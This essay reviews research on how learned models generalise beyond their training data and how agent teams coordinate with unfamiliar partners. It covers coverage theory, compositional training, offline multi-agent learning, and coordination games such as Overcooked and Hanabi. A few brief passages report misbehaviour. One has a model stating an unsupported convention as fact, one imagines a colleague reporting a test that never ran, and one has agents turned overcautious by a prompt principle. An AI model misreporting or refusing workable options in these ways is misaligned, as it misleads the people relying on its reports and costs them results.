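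On the second test, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of random guessing, however long the training lasted. The tables were random, so no learner could have worked out a missing entry, which makes this result weaker evidence against the model.

Chang and colleagues also found that the model had learned to represent equivalent pairs with similar internal vectors. These vectors formed tighter clusters where the data contained more evidence of equivalence, and formed no clusters for questions outside coverage. When the researchers altered the vectors, the model's answers changed accordingly, so the clusters helped produce the answers.

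### How much data full coverage takes

For a two-step task with n tokens, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner confined to k-coverage needs roughly nᶜ training examples to answer every new combination of available entries, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases. For k of 2 or more, they also proved that substantially less data is not enough for some tasks. Both results ignore logarithmic factors.

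To compare this with real training, they looked for the smallest data set that brought a model to 99% accuracy on new combinations soon after it had mastered its training examples. The measured exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models were no more data-efficient. Adding a third step raised the exponents to between 2.5 and 2.61. Mamba, a network with a different design, also gave an exponent within the predicted range.

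An exponent of 2.26 means doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The number of possible inputs grows eightfold, so the share needed for training falls. With 50 tokens, performance jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples, a third of the eligible inputs. A model can therefore use pattern matching to handle far more inputs than it has seen, but the amount of data it needs still grows quickly with the number of tokens.

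### When one symbol matters twice

Pattern matching has more trouble when the same part of an input affects the output in two ways. Suppose the second table in the example also depends on the second symbol. Then A 1 x and B 2 x may have different outputs, even though "A 1" and "B 2" both give red. Pairs that give the same color are now safe to swap only if they also share a second symbol. With 50 tokens, this cuts the average number of safe swaps for each pair from about 34 to less than one.

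Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. GPT-2 failed to generalise fully on such a task within the normal training period, even when its training set contained 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 eligible inputs. Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter version nor Mamba did better. GPT-2 reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal vectors showed that it had learned a separate version of each middle value, such as "red", for each second symbol, rather than a single representation of that value.

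Planning problems often have this structure, because an early choice can affect a later step both directly and through its other consequences. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why language models have struggled with planning, though they tested only artificial tasks.

Step-by-step reasoning helps more with the need for data than with the other problem. The researchers also trained models to write the middle value before the answer, making the correct output for B 2 z "red, R". In the three-step task, this lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data required by about 3.4 instead of six. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, because writing down each middle value turns a long problem into a series of single lookups.

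Path ambiguity remained, and although accuracy improved, it was still imperfect under conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary two-step task. This is probably because the original symbols are still available to the model at the second step. The data show that two pairs are interchangeable only when their second symbols match, so they do little to make the model rely on the colour alone.

### Rare combinations

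Researchers often call a test question in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data or if all its parts appeared in that data. A question can meet that standard and still have almost no support in the training data. Suppose we add a seventh example to the six, D 3 w → T, where "D 3" also gives red. The question D 3 z then uses only table entries that appeared in training ("D 3" gives red, and red with z gives R). But "D 3" has never appeared in the same context as another pair, so the learner cannot tell that it behaves like "A 1". Adding B 2 w → T would put D 3 z in the 1-coverage.

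In ordinary text, common words and facts appear in many contexts and rare ones in very few. Chang and colleagues argue that rare combinations can therefore fall outside coverage in practice, even though they are nominally in-distribution. Their samples were uniform, so they did not test this directly, but it fits the finding of Calderon and colleagues that large models store many rare facts but recall them less reliably than popular ones. Adding a thousand more examples of "A 1" would not help with D 3 z, so developers gain more from training examples that put a rare item in a context it shares with common ones.

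### Generalising without substitution

All of this applies to a model that can rely only on substitution. Chang and colleagues deliberately created that situation by using random tables, which have no regularities to discover, using different tables for the two steps, and starting with models that had no earlier training. Language, arithmetic and programming have many regularities, and the researchers describe two ways a model could use them to go beyond coverage.

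One mechanism is to learn a general property of an operation. A learner that knows the order of numbers doesn't matter in addition can get 57 + 38 from 38 + 57 without evidence from shared contexts. The other is to reuse an operation in a new position. Carrying a digit works the same way in every column of a long sum, so a learner that has mastered it in one column could apply it in the next. Chang and colleagues consider their list incomplete and did not measure how much large language models use either mechanism.

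To test more directly whether training can teach a model to combine skills, researchers have applied reinforcement learning to models that already have general training. Training on separate skills has usually not been enough. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needed both. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, yet in almost all cases the models failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on chains of them. Training on chains substantially improved performance on chains and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations.

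A few examples of combining skills can make a large difference to how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. It was first trained on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning brought substantial gains if the worked examples included chains of two problems, but no gain if they included only separate problems, even though the model could solve each kind of problem alone. This conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and *Select and Improve* does not resolve the disagreement.

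*Composition-RL* (2026) supports the view that a model can learn to combine familiar parts and then extend that skill to longer chains. It trained models on pairs of mathematics problems, linked so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this training raised accuracy from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion.

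Learning the separate skills still matters. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that first learned the component skills did better after reinforcement learning on combined problems than models that had studied combined problems from the start, with the number of examples and reasoning steps held equal.

Some structures remain difficult even after successful training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning enabled models to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and to find solutions with structures they had not seen. The models learned solutions that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided ones, and one lopsided form remained difficult throughout.

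The gains on longer chains cannot come from pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it. A swap replaces one fragment with another of the same length, so no series of swaps turns a chain of two problems into a chain of five. The models must have learned something more general about passing a result from one step to the next. Their training data had to show how to combine steps, but it did not have to include anything close to each test question. However, these are small models on narrow tasks, and their original training text surely contained some multi-step reasoning, so none learned to combine skills from scratch.

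### Unfamiliar games

Much larger models have now done well on a test designed to be unlike their training. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a solution. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. But The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The scoring made these results look especially bad because it squares a player's efficiency relative to people. A model that solves a level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets about 1% for it.

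Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared it with about 500 members of the public who had not been selected for puzzle skill. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. As it played, it invented a compact notation for its notes on each game's objects, rules and plans.

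Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the changed settings as closer to real use and not specific to this test. The model and its training data were the same in both setups, so a gap in the data cannot explain the difference in scores. Better memory made up most of the shortfall, much as a written record helped the GPT-4 teams in Li and colleagues' bomb game.

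Outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data, which may have included practice on similar games. If so, the test was more familiar than its designers intended. But such practice would mainly teach a model how to investigate a new game, and a model that can do that does not need training data on that particular game. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike many real situations. They are also for one player, so the score does not show how well Astra would coordinate with a new partner.

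### A problem nobody had solved

The training data cannot have contained the answer to an open mathematical problem. One such problem concerned 3-SAT, which is deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Checking every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, faster methods might reduce the exponent, but the time would still grow exponentially.

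On October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The running time of the new algorithm is governed by 2 raised to a power of order

n × log log n / √(log n)

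This power eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, however small. The result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An internal Claude model had independently found a refutation ten days before the announcement. The model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

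The algorithm has no practical use as it stands. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to checking every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The problem was still a hard test of generalisation, because researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis, and a model that merely repeated the assumptions in its training text would have supported it.

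K-coverage is useful because it predicts, before any test, which questions a pattern matcher will get wrong. Coverage could also explain success on a long proof, since the proof consists of small steps that may each be familiar. Chang and colleagues' results on step-by-step reasoning lend this some support. But nobody can list the familiar steps in a large model's training data or determine which theorems they lead to, so this explanation can't predict failures in advance. If every success counts as a combination of familiar steps, the explanation no longer rules anything out.

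Step 1 is also a claim about reliability, and a single discovery is poor evidence of reliability. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved less than 10% of the problems it was given. That is an extraordinary record on questions that had defeated experts, but users of such a system need a way to tell its successes from its failures, and a Lean proof provides one. ARC-AGI-3 is the stronger evidence against step 1 as first stated, because Astra solved nearly everything in it.

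Coverage therefore limits pattern matching, but not everything a trained model can do. A model that can only substitute one piece for another will be reliable where its data repeatedly show which pieces are interchangeable, and will do little better than guess elsewhere. A model that has learned a general rule, or a general way of finding one, can be reliable well beyond those cases. To predict whether a model will fail in a new situation, one has to know whether the situation follows a rule, and whether the model has learned that rule or can discover it from what it observes.

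## Why joint situations are harder to cover

According to step 3 of the argument, training data cover a team's joint situations more thinly than single-agent situations. The number of possible joint actions does grow quickly with team size. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions at each step and 10 billion sequences over two steps, compared with 100 two-step sequences for one agent.

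A learner might still need examples of only a few of these. Since 2022, researchers in offline reinforcement learning have worked out which ones. There, a learner has a fixed log of past actions and rewards and cannot try anything new. Their theorems give the most precise version of step 3, although they concern much simpler learners than language models.

### What an equilibrium requires

Researchers usually model the interaction as a Markov game. At each step, all agents observe the current state and act at the same time. The joint action determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may include randomness. The agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could increase its expected total reward by switching policies while the others kept theirs.

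A single agent can learn from a very limited log. Suppose a log records only one delivery route, the fastest one. A learner can assume that every unrecorded road is terrible and follow the recorded route. This precaution is known as pessimism. The learner doesn't need to find out that the other roads are slower. Data that cover one good policy have single-policy coverage.

The same approach fails in games. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) and *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) both showed this for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a simple example, a player called Row picks Top or Bottom while a player called Column picks Left or Right. Column then pays Row the amount in the chosen cell of a table.

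Suppose the log contains only Top-Left, where Column pays Row 0.25. Top-Left is an equilibrium if Row would receive no more than 0.25 by switching to Bottom-Left and Column would pay at least 0.25 by switching to Top-Right. The log contains neither of those cells, so the learner cannot tell whether Top-Left is an equilibrium. It also cannot assume the worst about the missing payments, because a payment that is bad for one player is good for the other.

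Cui and Du proved that even one missing cell can be too many. In their example, the log covers three of the four cells.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | not in the log | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is Top-Left if the missing payoff is 0 and Bottom-Right if it is 1. A learner cannot tell these two games apart by collecting more data on the other three cells. Whatever policies it picks, the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

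Being pessimistic for both players does not help here. The algorithms in both papers make a low estimate of each payment for Row and a high one for Column. The two estimates converge as data accumulate, but for the missing cell they stay at 0 and 1. Row therefore plans for the game in which Top-Left is the equilibrium and picks Top, while Column plans for the other game and picks Right. They end up at Top-Right, which is not an equilibrium in either game.

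In Zhong and colleagues' example, each player has three actions, and the log contains two cells, both of which pay 0. One cell is the equilibrium of one possible game, and the other is the equilibrium of a second. The log therefore contains the right answer whichever game is being played, but there is no way to tell from the log which cell it is.

### Covering departures by one agent

To confirm that a joint policy is an equilibrium, a learner needs data on what happens when any one agent departs from it, but not on what happens when several depart at once. Data have unilateral coverage if they include an equilibrium and every such single departure. In a game with several steps, the departing agent may depart at every step, so the data must also cover the states these departures lead to.

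If n agents each have m actions in a given state, each can switch to m − 1 others, so unilateral coverage requires n(m − 1) + 1 joint actions. For five agents with ten actions each, that is 5 × 9 + 1 = 46.

| Type of coverage | What the log contains | Joint actions needed in one state | Enough to learn an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | 1 | No |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and all departures by one agent | 46 | Yes |
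| Uniform | Every joint action | 100,000 | Yes |

The gap between the last two rows widens quickly as agents are added. With ten agents, unilateral coverage requires 91 joint actions and uniform coverage requires 10 billion. Cui and Du proved that unilateral coverage is enough for two-player zero-sum games and that no weaker condition is enough for all such games. Their later paper, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), extends the first result to games with many players and separate rewards.

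The figure of 46 assumes that each agent has one fixed action at the equilibrium, but agents often have to randomise instead. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so both players have to choose at random. Unilateral coverage then includes all four combinations. If five agents all randomise over ten actions, it includes all 100,000 combinations.

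Even then, the amount of data need not grow as fast as the number of joint actions. An agent needs to know its average reward against the others' random choices, and a learner can estimate an average without estimating every case accurately. Suppose the learner has 100 noisy observations of each of 100 quantities. If it allows for error in each quantity separately, each margin is roughly 1/√100, or 0.1, and the average of the 100 cautious estimates is off by the same amount. If it pools all 10,000 observations, the margin for the average is roughly 1/√10,000, or 0.01. By reasoning about whole policies this way, Cui and Du obtained data requirements that grow with the sum of the agents' action counts (50 in the example) rather than their product.

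The exponential count of joint actions therefore overstates the problem. The theorems support a weaker version of step 3, in which a team needs data on many cases that a single learner could ignore, and the number of these cases can grow roughly in proportion to team size.

### Checking coverage without knowing the answer

Unilateral coverage is difficult to verify because checking whether a log covers every departure from an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium, which is what the learner is trying to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". Cui and Du's algorithms can still succeed without information about how good the coverage is, but their users cannot tell whether the guarantee applies to a particular log.

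Chen and Zhang's solution starts from a known joint policy, such as the agents' current behaviour. It penalises each agent more the further that agent's policy moves from this reference. The log then has to cover cases where a single agent departs from the reference, and anyone can check whether it does.

With this solution, the learner finds an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which may differ from an equilibrium of the original game. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to a broader class of games, but its bound on the remaining error includes a factor that again grows exponentially with the number of agents, n. The factor is e^(ηn), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 1, it is about 148 for five agents and 22,000 for ten. Because the factor is part of an upper bound, actual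 errors may be much smaller.

An earlier paper, *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023), relaxes unilateral coverage without changing the game. If a log lacks an agent's most profitable departure but has many examples of one that is nearly as profitable, the paper's method can use that one instead, with a small error. Its coverage condition is never stricter than unilateral coverage and is sometimes much looser, although in the worst case the two are the same. Researchers still use unilateral coverage as a standard assumption. For example, *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games in which players have private information.

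### Teams with a shared goal

The members of an agent team usually share a goal, which can make learning much easier. *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if all agents observe the same state and receive the same reward, their problem is equivalent to that of one learner whose actions are the team's joint actions. Like the delivery driver, a central controller can then be pessimistic about everything outside the log, and the log needs to cover only one good joint policy. In the example, the team needs data on one joint action per state instead of 46.

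An equilibrium may not be the best outcome for such a team, because two agents can be stuck with a poor joint action that neither can improve by changing alone, although both would do better if they changed together.

Central control matters because agents that choose separately may make incompatible choices. *AlberDICE* (2023) includes a game for two agents in which the best joint actions are AB and BA. If a log contains only these two, in equal numbers, each agent chose A and B half the time each. If two new agents copy these frequencies independently, half of their joint actions will be AA or BB, which never occur in the log.

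More examples of success do not necessarily solve this problem. If the log contained only AB, each agent could copy its own part and the team would succeed. Adding BA gives the learner a second good solution, but the agents may then copy different examples and produce AA or BB. In the *AlberDICE* experiments, some established methods settled on joint actions that were not in the data, and the results suggested that the problem was worse when the data was more varied or several solutions were equally good. The agents could avoid a mismatch if both followed a convention, such as the first agent always choosing A.

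Real agent teams fall between these cases. A team comes close to central control if a lead agent assigns every task, but not if peers choose their own tasks. Unlike the two agents in this game, peers can exchange messages before they act, but the messages help only if each agent interprets them correctly and does what it promised.

### How far the theory applies to language models

Developers do not train language models on logs of games with recorded rewards, and hardly anyone who sets up a team of coding agents wants a Nash equilibrium. The theorems therefore do not give the amount of text a model needs to work in a team.

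Results on imitation are somewhat closer to the case of language models, since pretraining fits a model to recorded human behaviour. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that a learner that only imitates recorded equilibrium play may be unable to learn an equilibrium if the record lacks relevant departures from that play, however much data it contains. Similarly, someone who memorised only chess games between grandmasters would rarely see how to punish a beginner's mistake, because grandmasters seldom make one. Records of competent people working together may likewise contain few examples of how to respond when a colleague confidently reports the result of a test that never ran.

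Some experimental evidence supports adding such cases, though it doesn't come from language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were motivated by teams of language-model agents but tested small neural networks in simulated games, including the cooking game Overcooked. The networks learned from comparisons between recorded games. Adding trivial behaviour to expert demonstrations improved performance significantly, and data that included departures by one agent also helped.

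The main reason to doubt that the theorems apply is that their worst cases allow an unseen joint action to have any reward. In practice, the rewards of joint actions often follow a rule. Suppose five agents each translate one chapter of a book, and the book's quality is the sum of its chapters' quality. If each agent has ten ways of translating its chapter, the 46 joint actions needed for unilateral coverage determine the quality of all 100,000. The learner can measure how much each change to a single chapter raises or lowers the total, then add up those effects. Zhong and colleagues' theorems allow for rules of this general kind. They assume that rewards depend on a limited number of known features, and they require data that cover the relevant features, not each joint action separately.

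When agents translate different chapters of a book, the quality of the whole can't be judged from each chapter separately if their choices interact. If two agents choose different English names for the same character, each chapter may be good while the book is confusing. Records in which only one agent changed its chapter don't show how two changes will combine. A language model may still foresee the clash, because it has learned about translation, names and readers from other text. It can also ask the other translators which name they are using, which a learner limited to a fixed log cannot do.

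Step 3 is therefore sound as a claim about separate examples, but much weaker as a claim about reliability. As with the new combinations in k-coverage, many unseen joint actions do little harm if the model has learned how they behave. They are dangerous when the agents' choices interact and the model has not learned the relevant rule and has no way to find out what the other agents are doing.

### When agents lack information

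A team can also fail at a joint problem that its members would understand if they could see all of it. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four models that were each given one sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else). Each model saw only a yes-or-no question about whether the largest US stock-market launch by an AI startup in 2026 would come from its own sector, and estimated the probability. The four probabilities added up to 250%, but they should have added up to 100% because exactly one sector can have the largest launch.

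Each answer was a valid probability on its own, and the contradiction appeared only when software combined the four. Kotawala measures the size of the contradiction as the distance from the team's probabilities to the nearest consistent set. For a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, this distance is usually the difference between the total and 1, divided by the square root of the number of outcomes. Here the distance is (2.5 − 1)/√4, or about 0.75.

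Missing training data are an unlikely cause, since the rule that such probabilities must add up to 1 appears in any introduction to probability. To measure the effect of missing information, Kotawala tested models on 20 lists of outcomes under two conditions. In the first, each model saw only its assigned outcome. In the second, it also saw the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' earlier answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, and results improved on 16 lists, stayed the same on one and worsened on three. Because the second condition added all this information at once, the test cannot show which parts helped.

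In another test, giving each model web search results for its own question did not help. The average distance on 30 lists rose slightly, from 0.260 to 0.283. The search results added facts about one sector but no information about the other models' answers.

More capable models produced smaller inconsistencies on average, but not fewer. Kotawala used software to build each combined forecast, taking each answer from one of four models chosen at random. With a group of mid-range models, 94% of the forecasts for exclusive outcomes were inconsistent, with an average distance of 0.118. With a stronger group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% were inconsistent, but the average distance fell to 0.072. GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode in this test.

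The models that saw the full list and the rule still gave inconsistent answers on every list, so missing information is not the only cause. A planning agent with a strong reasoning model, which could question the specialists and submit a combined answer, produced consistent probabilities in all 200 trials, using about 6.7 calls per outcome. Ordinary software can achieve the same consistency without extra calls, typically by subtracting an equal share of the excess from each probability, if someone has specified which outcomes belong together.

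Kotawala warns that consistent probabilities may still be wrong, because four models' forecasts can add up to 100% and still favour the wrong sector. But the experiments identify a kind of team failure that more training examples would be a poor way to fix. A specialist that sees only one question cannot take account of the other three unless another agent or the surrounding software passes them on, however many forecasts it has learned from.

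## Unfamiliar partners and groups

If teams are unreliable because their training covers too few joint situations, agents should do worse with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. Researchers test this by comparing an agent's self-play and cross-play scores. The self-play score comes from games with its training partner, usually a copy of itself, and the cross-play score comes from games with a partner from a separate training run. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without further training.

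### Two equally good signals

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from another run may settle on a different one, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play steers agents away from it because it is worth less.

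Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable options during training. An agent can no longer rely on its partner choosing, say, lever 4, because the relabelling may turn that choice into any of the nine interchangeable levers. Only the tenth lever stays the same. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of two strategies π₁ and π₂, whereas Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. The method works only if someone can list those relabellings in advance.

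More data about the levers would not help the self-play agents. They can try all 100 joint actions in training, which is uniform coverage, and still fail with a stranger because they and the stranger lack a shared convention, as in the *AlberDICE* game.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Cat & Dog, a game in which the same difficulty arises with a message. Alice sees a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes. The pair scores 10 if both players use the same code and −10 if they use opposite ones, so the average is 0 if each picks a code at random. Removing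 the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it is the best choice with a stranger.

### Thin data or a missing convention

An agent can also score low in cross-play for the simpler reason that it never saw some of the possible signals in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with another guessing game, in which Alice can press any of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always work out whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Agents trained in self-play still failed with strangers, because a Bob whose partner always pressed the same button had never seen the other bulbs. When the researchers trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he scored perfectly with everyone.

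Gessler and colleagues found that this kind of gap explained much of the difficulty with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a video game long used to study cooperation. Two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen, and both can see everything. In one layout, small neural networks scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. The researchers then collected positions from games between separately trained agents and started new self-play games from them. The agents still trained only with their own partners, so they had no chance to agree on conventions with other agents, but their cross-play score rose to 140. In another layout it rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In a third, the cross-play score remained 71 points below the self-play score.

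For their new version of the game, OvercookedV2, the researchers restricted what each cook can see. Only one cook can see the recipe, which changes during play, and the other has to find it out. The layouts come in three kinds:

- In Grounded Coordination, a button shows the recipe to both cooks but costs points.
- In Test-time, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code as they play.
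- In Demo Cook, one cook can put the first ingredient into a shared pot, and the other can infer the recipe from it.

Training from more varied starting positions was no longer enough for agents to coordinate well with unfamiliar partners. In the simpler Grounded Coordination layout, standard self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with unfamiliar ones (cross-play). Scores can be negative because wrong dishes lose points. Wider coverage of positions raised the cross-play score only to −17. In the simpler Demo Cook layout, it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, still well below the self-play score of 170. None of the four training methods Gessler and colleagues tried, including Other-Play, closed the gap. These networks don't produce statements, so the results show poor coordination rather than hallucination.

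### Language models that assume a shared code

One might expect language models to do better, because they can reason about a partner and their training data includes a great deal about cooperation. Hayler and colleagues tested them in nine small games and told them that they would play with separately developed partners. Some models chose one action at a time, while others wrote a complete program for both roles in a single attempt before play began.

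In Cat & Dog, the programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play. Two programs that the same model wrote in separate runs averaged 2.41, and programs by different models averaged −0.51. All the models could have scored 5 by removing the wall. Separately written programs did badly partly because several codes seemed obvious. Some programs used alphabetical order and paired the cat with "light on". Others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with "light off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, because in German the word for dog comes before the word for cat.

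Models that chose their actions one at a time made similar mistakes. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better, but chose light on for cat as the usual meaning. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called the opposite code the natural convention. Gemini's choice was partly a deliberate gamble. GPT-5.2 stated as fact, without support, that a convention existed, which is a hallucination about the state of the task. The failure therefore involved both hallucination and poor coordination.

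Greater capability did not reliably prevent this. The fairly small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking relied on the light. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86, and Hayler and colleagues report that the model assumed a shared convention more often. Results for newer models were mixed. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at its highest reasoning setting.

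Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help either. A model that consistently settled on the same code could have scored 10 with its copy. GPT-5.2 cut its use of the safe option from about 75% to 5% and turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

A short written principle worked much better. It told agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. With this principle in their prompts, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in Cat & Dog. Worked examples of good coordination from three other games did not have this effect, although there were only five games per pairing.

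The principle also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, partners can try a code and keep it if it works. GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points without the principle. With it, the model took the safe option in every round and averaged 50.

Shared language sometimes helped unfamiliar partners coordinate. In a small card game with two equally good solutions, programs written by different models independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 out of 10. A learner that ignores the names of the cards and actions would have had to take a safe option worth 8.

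### Coding agents and separately written partners

Later the same month, a study with some of the same researchers reached a far more favourable result. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave stronger models programming tools. Each model had up to two hours to write a program for playing a game, test it in self-play and revise it. The model had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

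The researchers ran this process six times per model, with a differently worded prompt each time, and paired the resulting programs. The table gives average scores in OvercookedV2, with self-play before each arrow and cross-play after it. Cross-play pairs programs or networks from separate runs of the same method.

| Layout | Standard self-play | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
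| Demo Cook Simple | 172 → 36 | 198 → 197 | 198 → 191 | 200 → 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 → 40 | 202 → 193 | 213 → 211 | 212 → 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 → −55 | 139 → 130 | 138 → 137 | 134 → 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 → −12 | 147 → 130 | 152 → 150 | 158 → 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 → −81 | 172 → 168 | 161 → 155 | 174 → 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 → −30 | 209 → 120 | 214 → 177 | 231 → 218 |

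Most of the gap has disappeared. With their own partners, the coding agents scored lower than standard self-play in both Grounded Coordination layouts, probably because they gave up points to use the button instead of relying on a private code without a penalty. But they lost little or nothing with unfamiliar partners in the simple layout. Claude Opus 5 has the largest remaining gap, in Test-time Wide, where its score fell from 209 to 120, though the best earlier method scored only 23 there in cross-play.

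Programs written by different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting tested, they scored higher than the best earlier method did when its separate runs were paired with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players have to learn from each other's moves. In the version with nine cards and imperfect memory, Other-Play scored 0, two human players averaged 5.7 over 25 games, and separately written programs by Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9.

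The programs include some detailed methods for working with unfamiliar partners. In one Test-time layout, a cook written by Fable 5.1 considers 17 interpretations of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each after deliveries. A program by Astra places a marker, watches which ingredient the other cook adds, and uses the marker again if it had the intended effect. Both programs can learn what the signals mean during the game, so neither needs to have seen its partner's code before.

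### Hanabi with and without written conventions

Hanabi is a harder test of conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give a limited number of hints, and try to play cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. Experienced players agree beforehand on what hints mean. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the first level of the H-group conventions, a written set that people use. They tested the agents' programs in games with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows the H-group conventions.

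| Method | Self-play | Separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows H-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by Fable's program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

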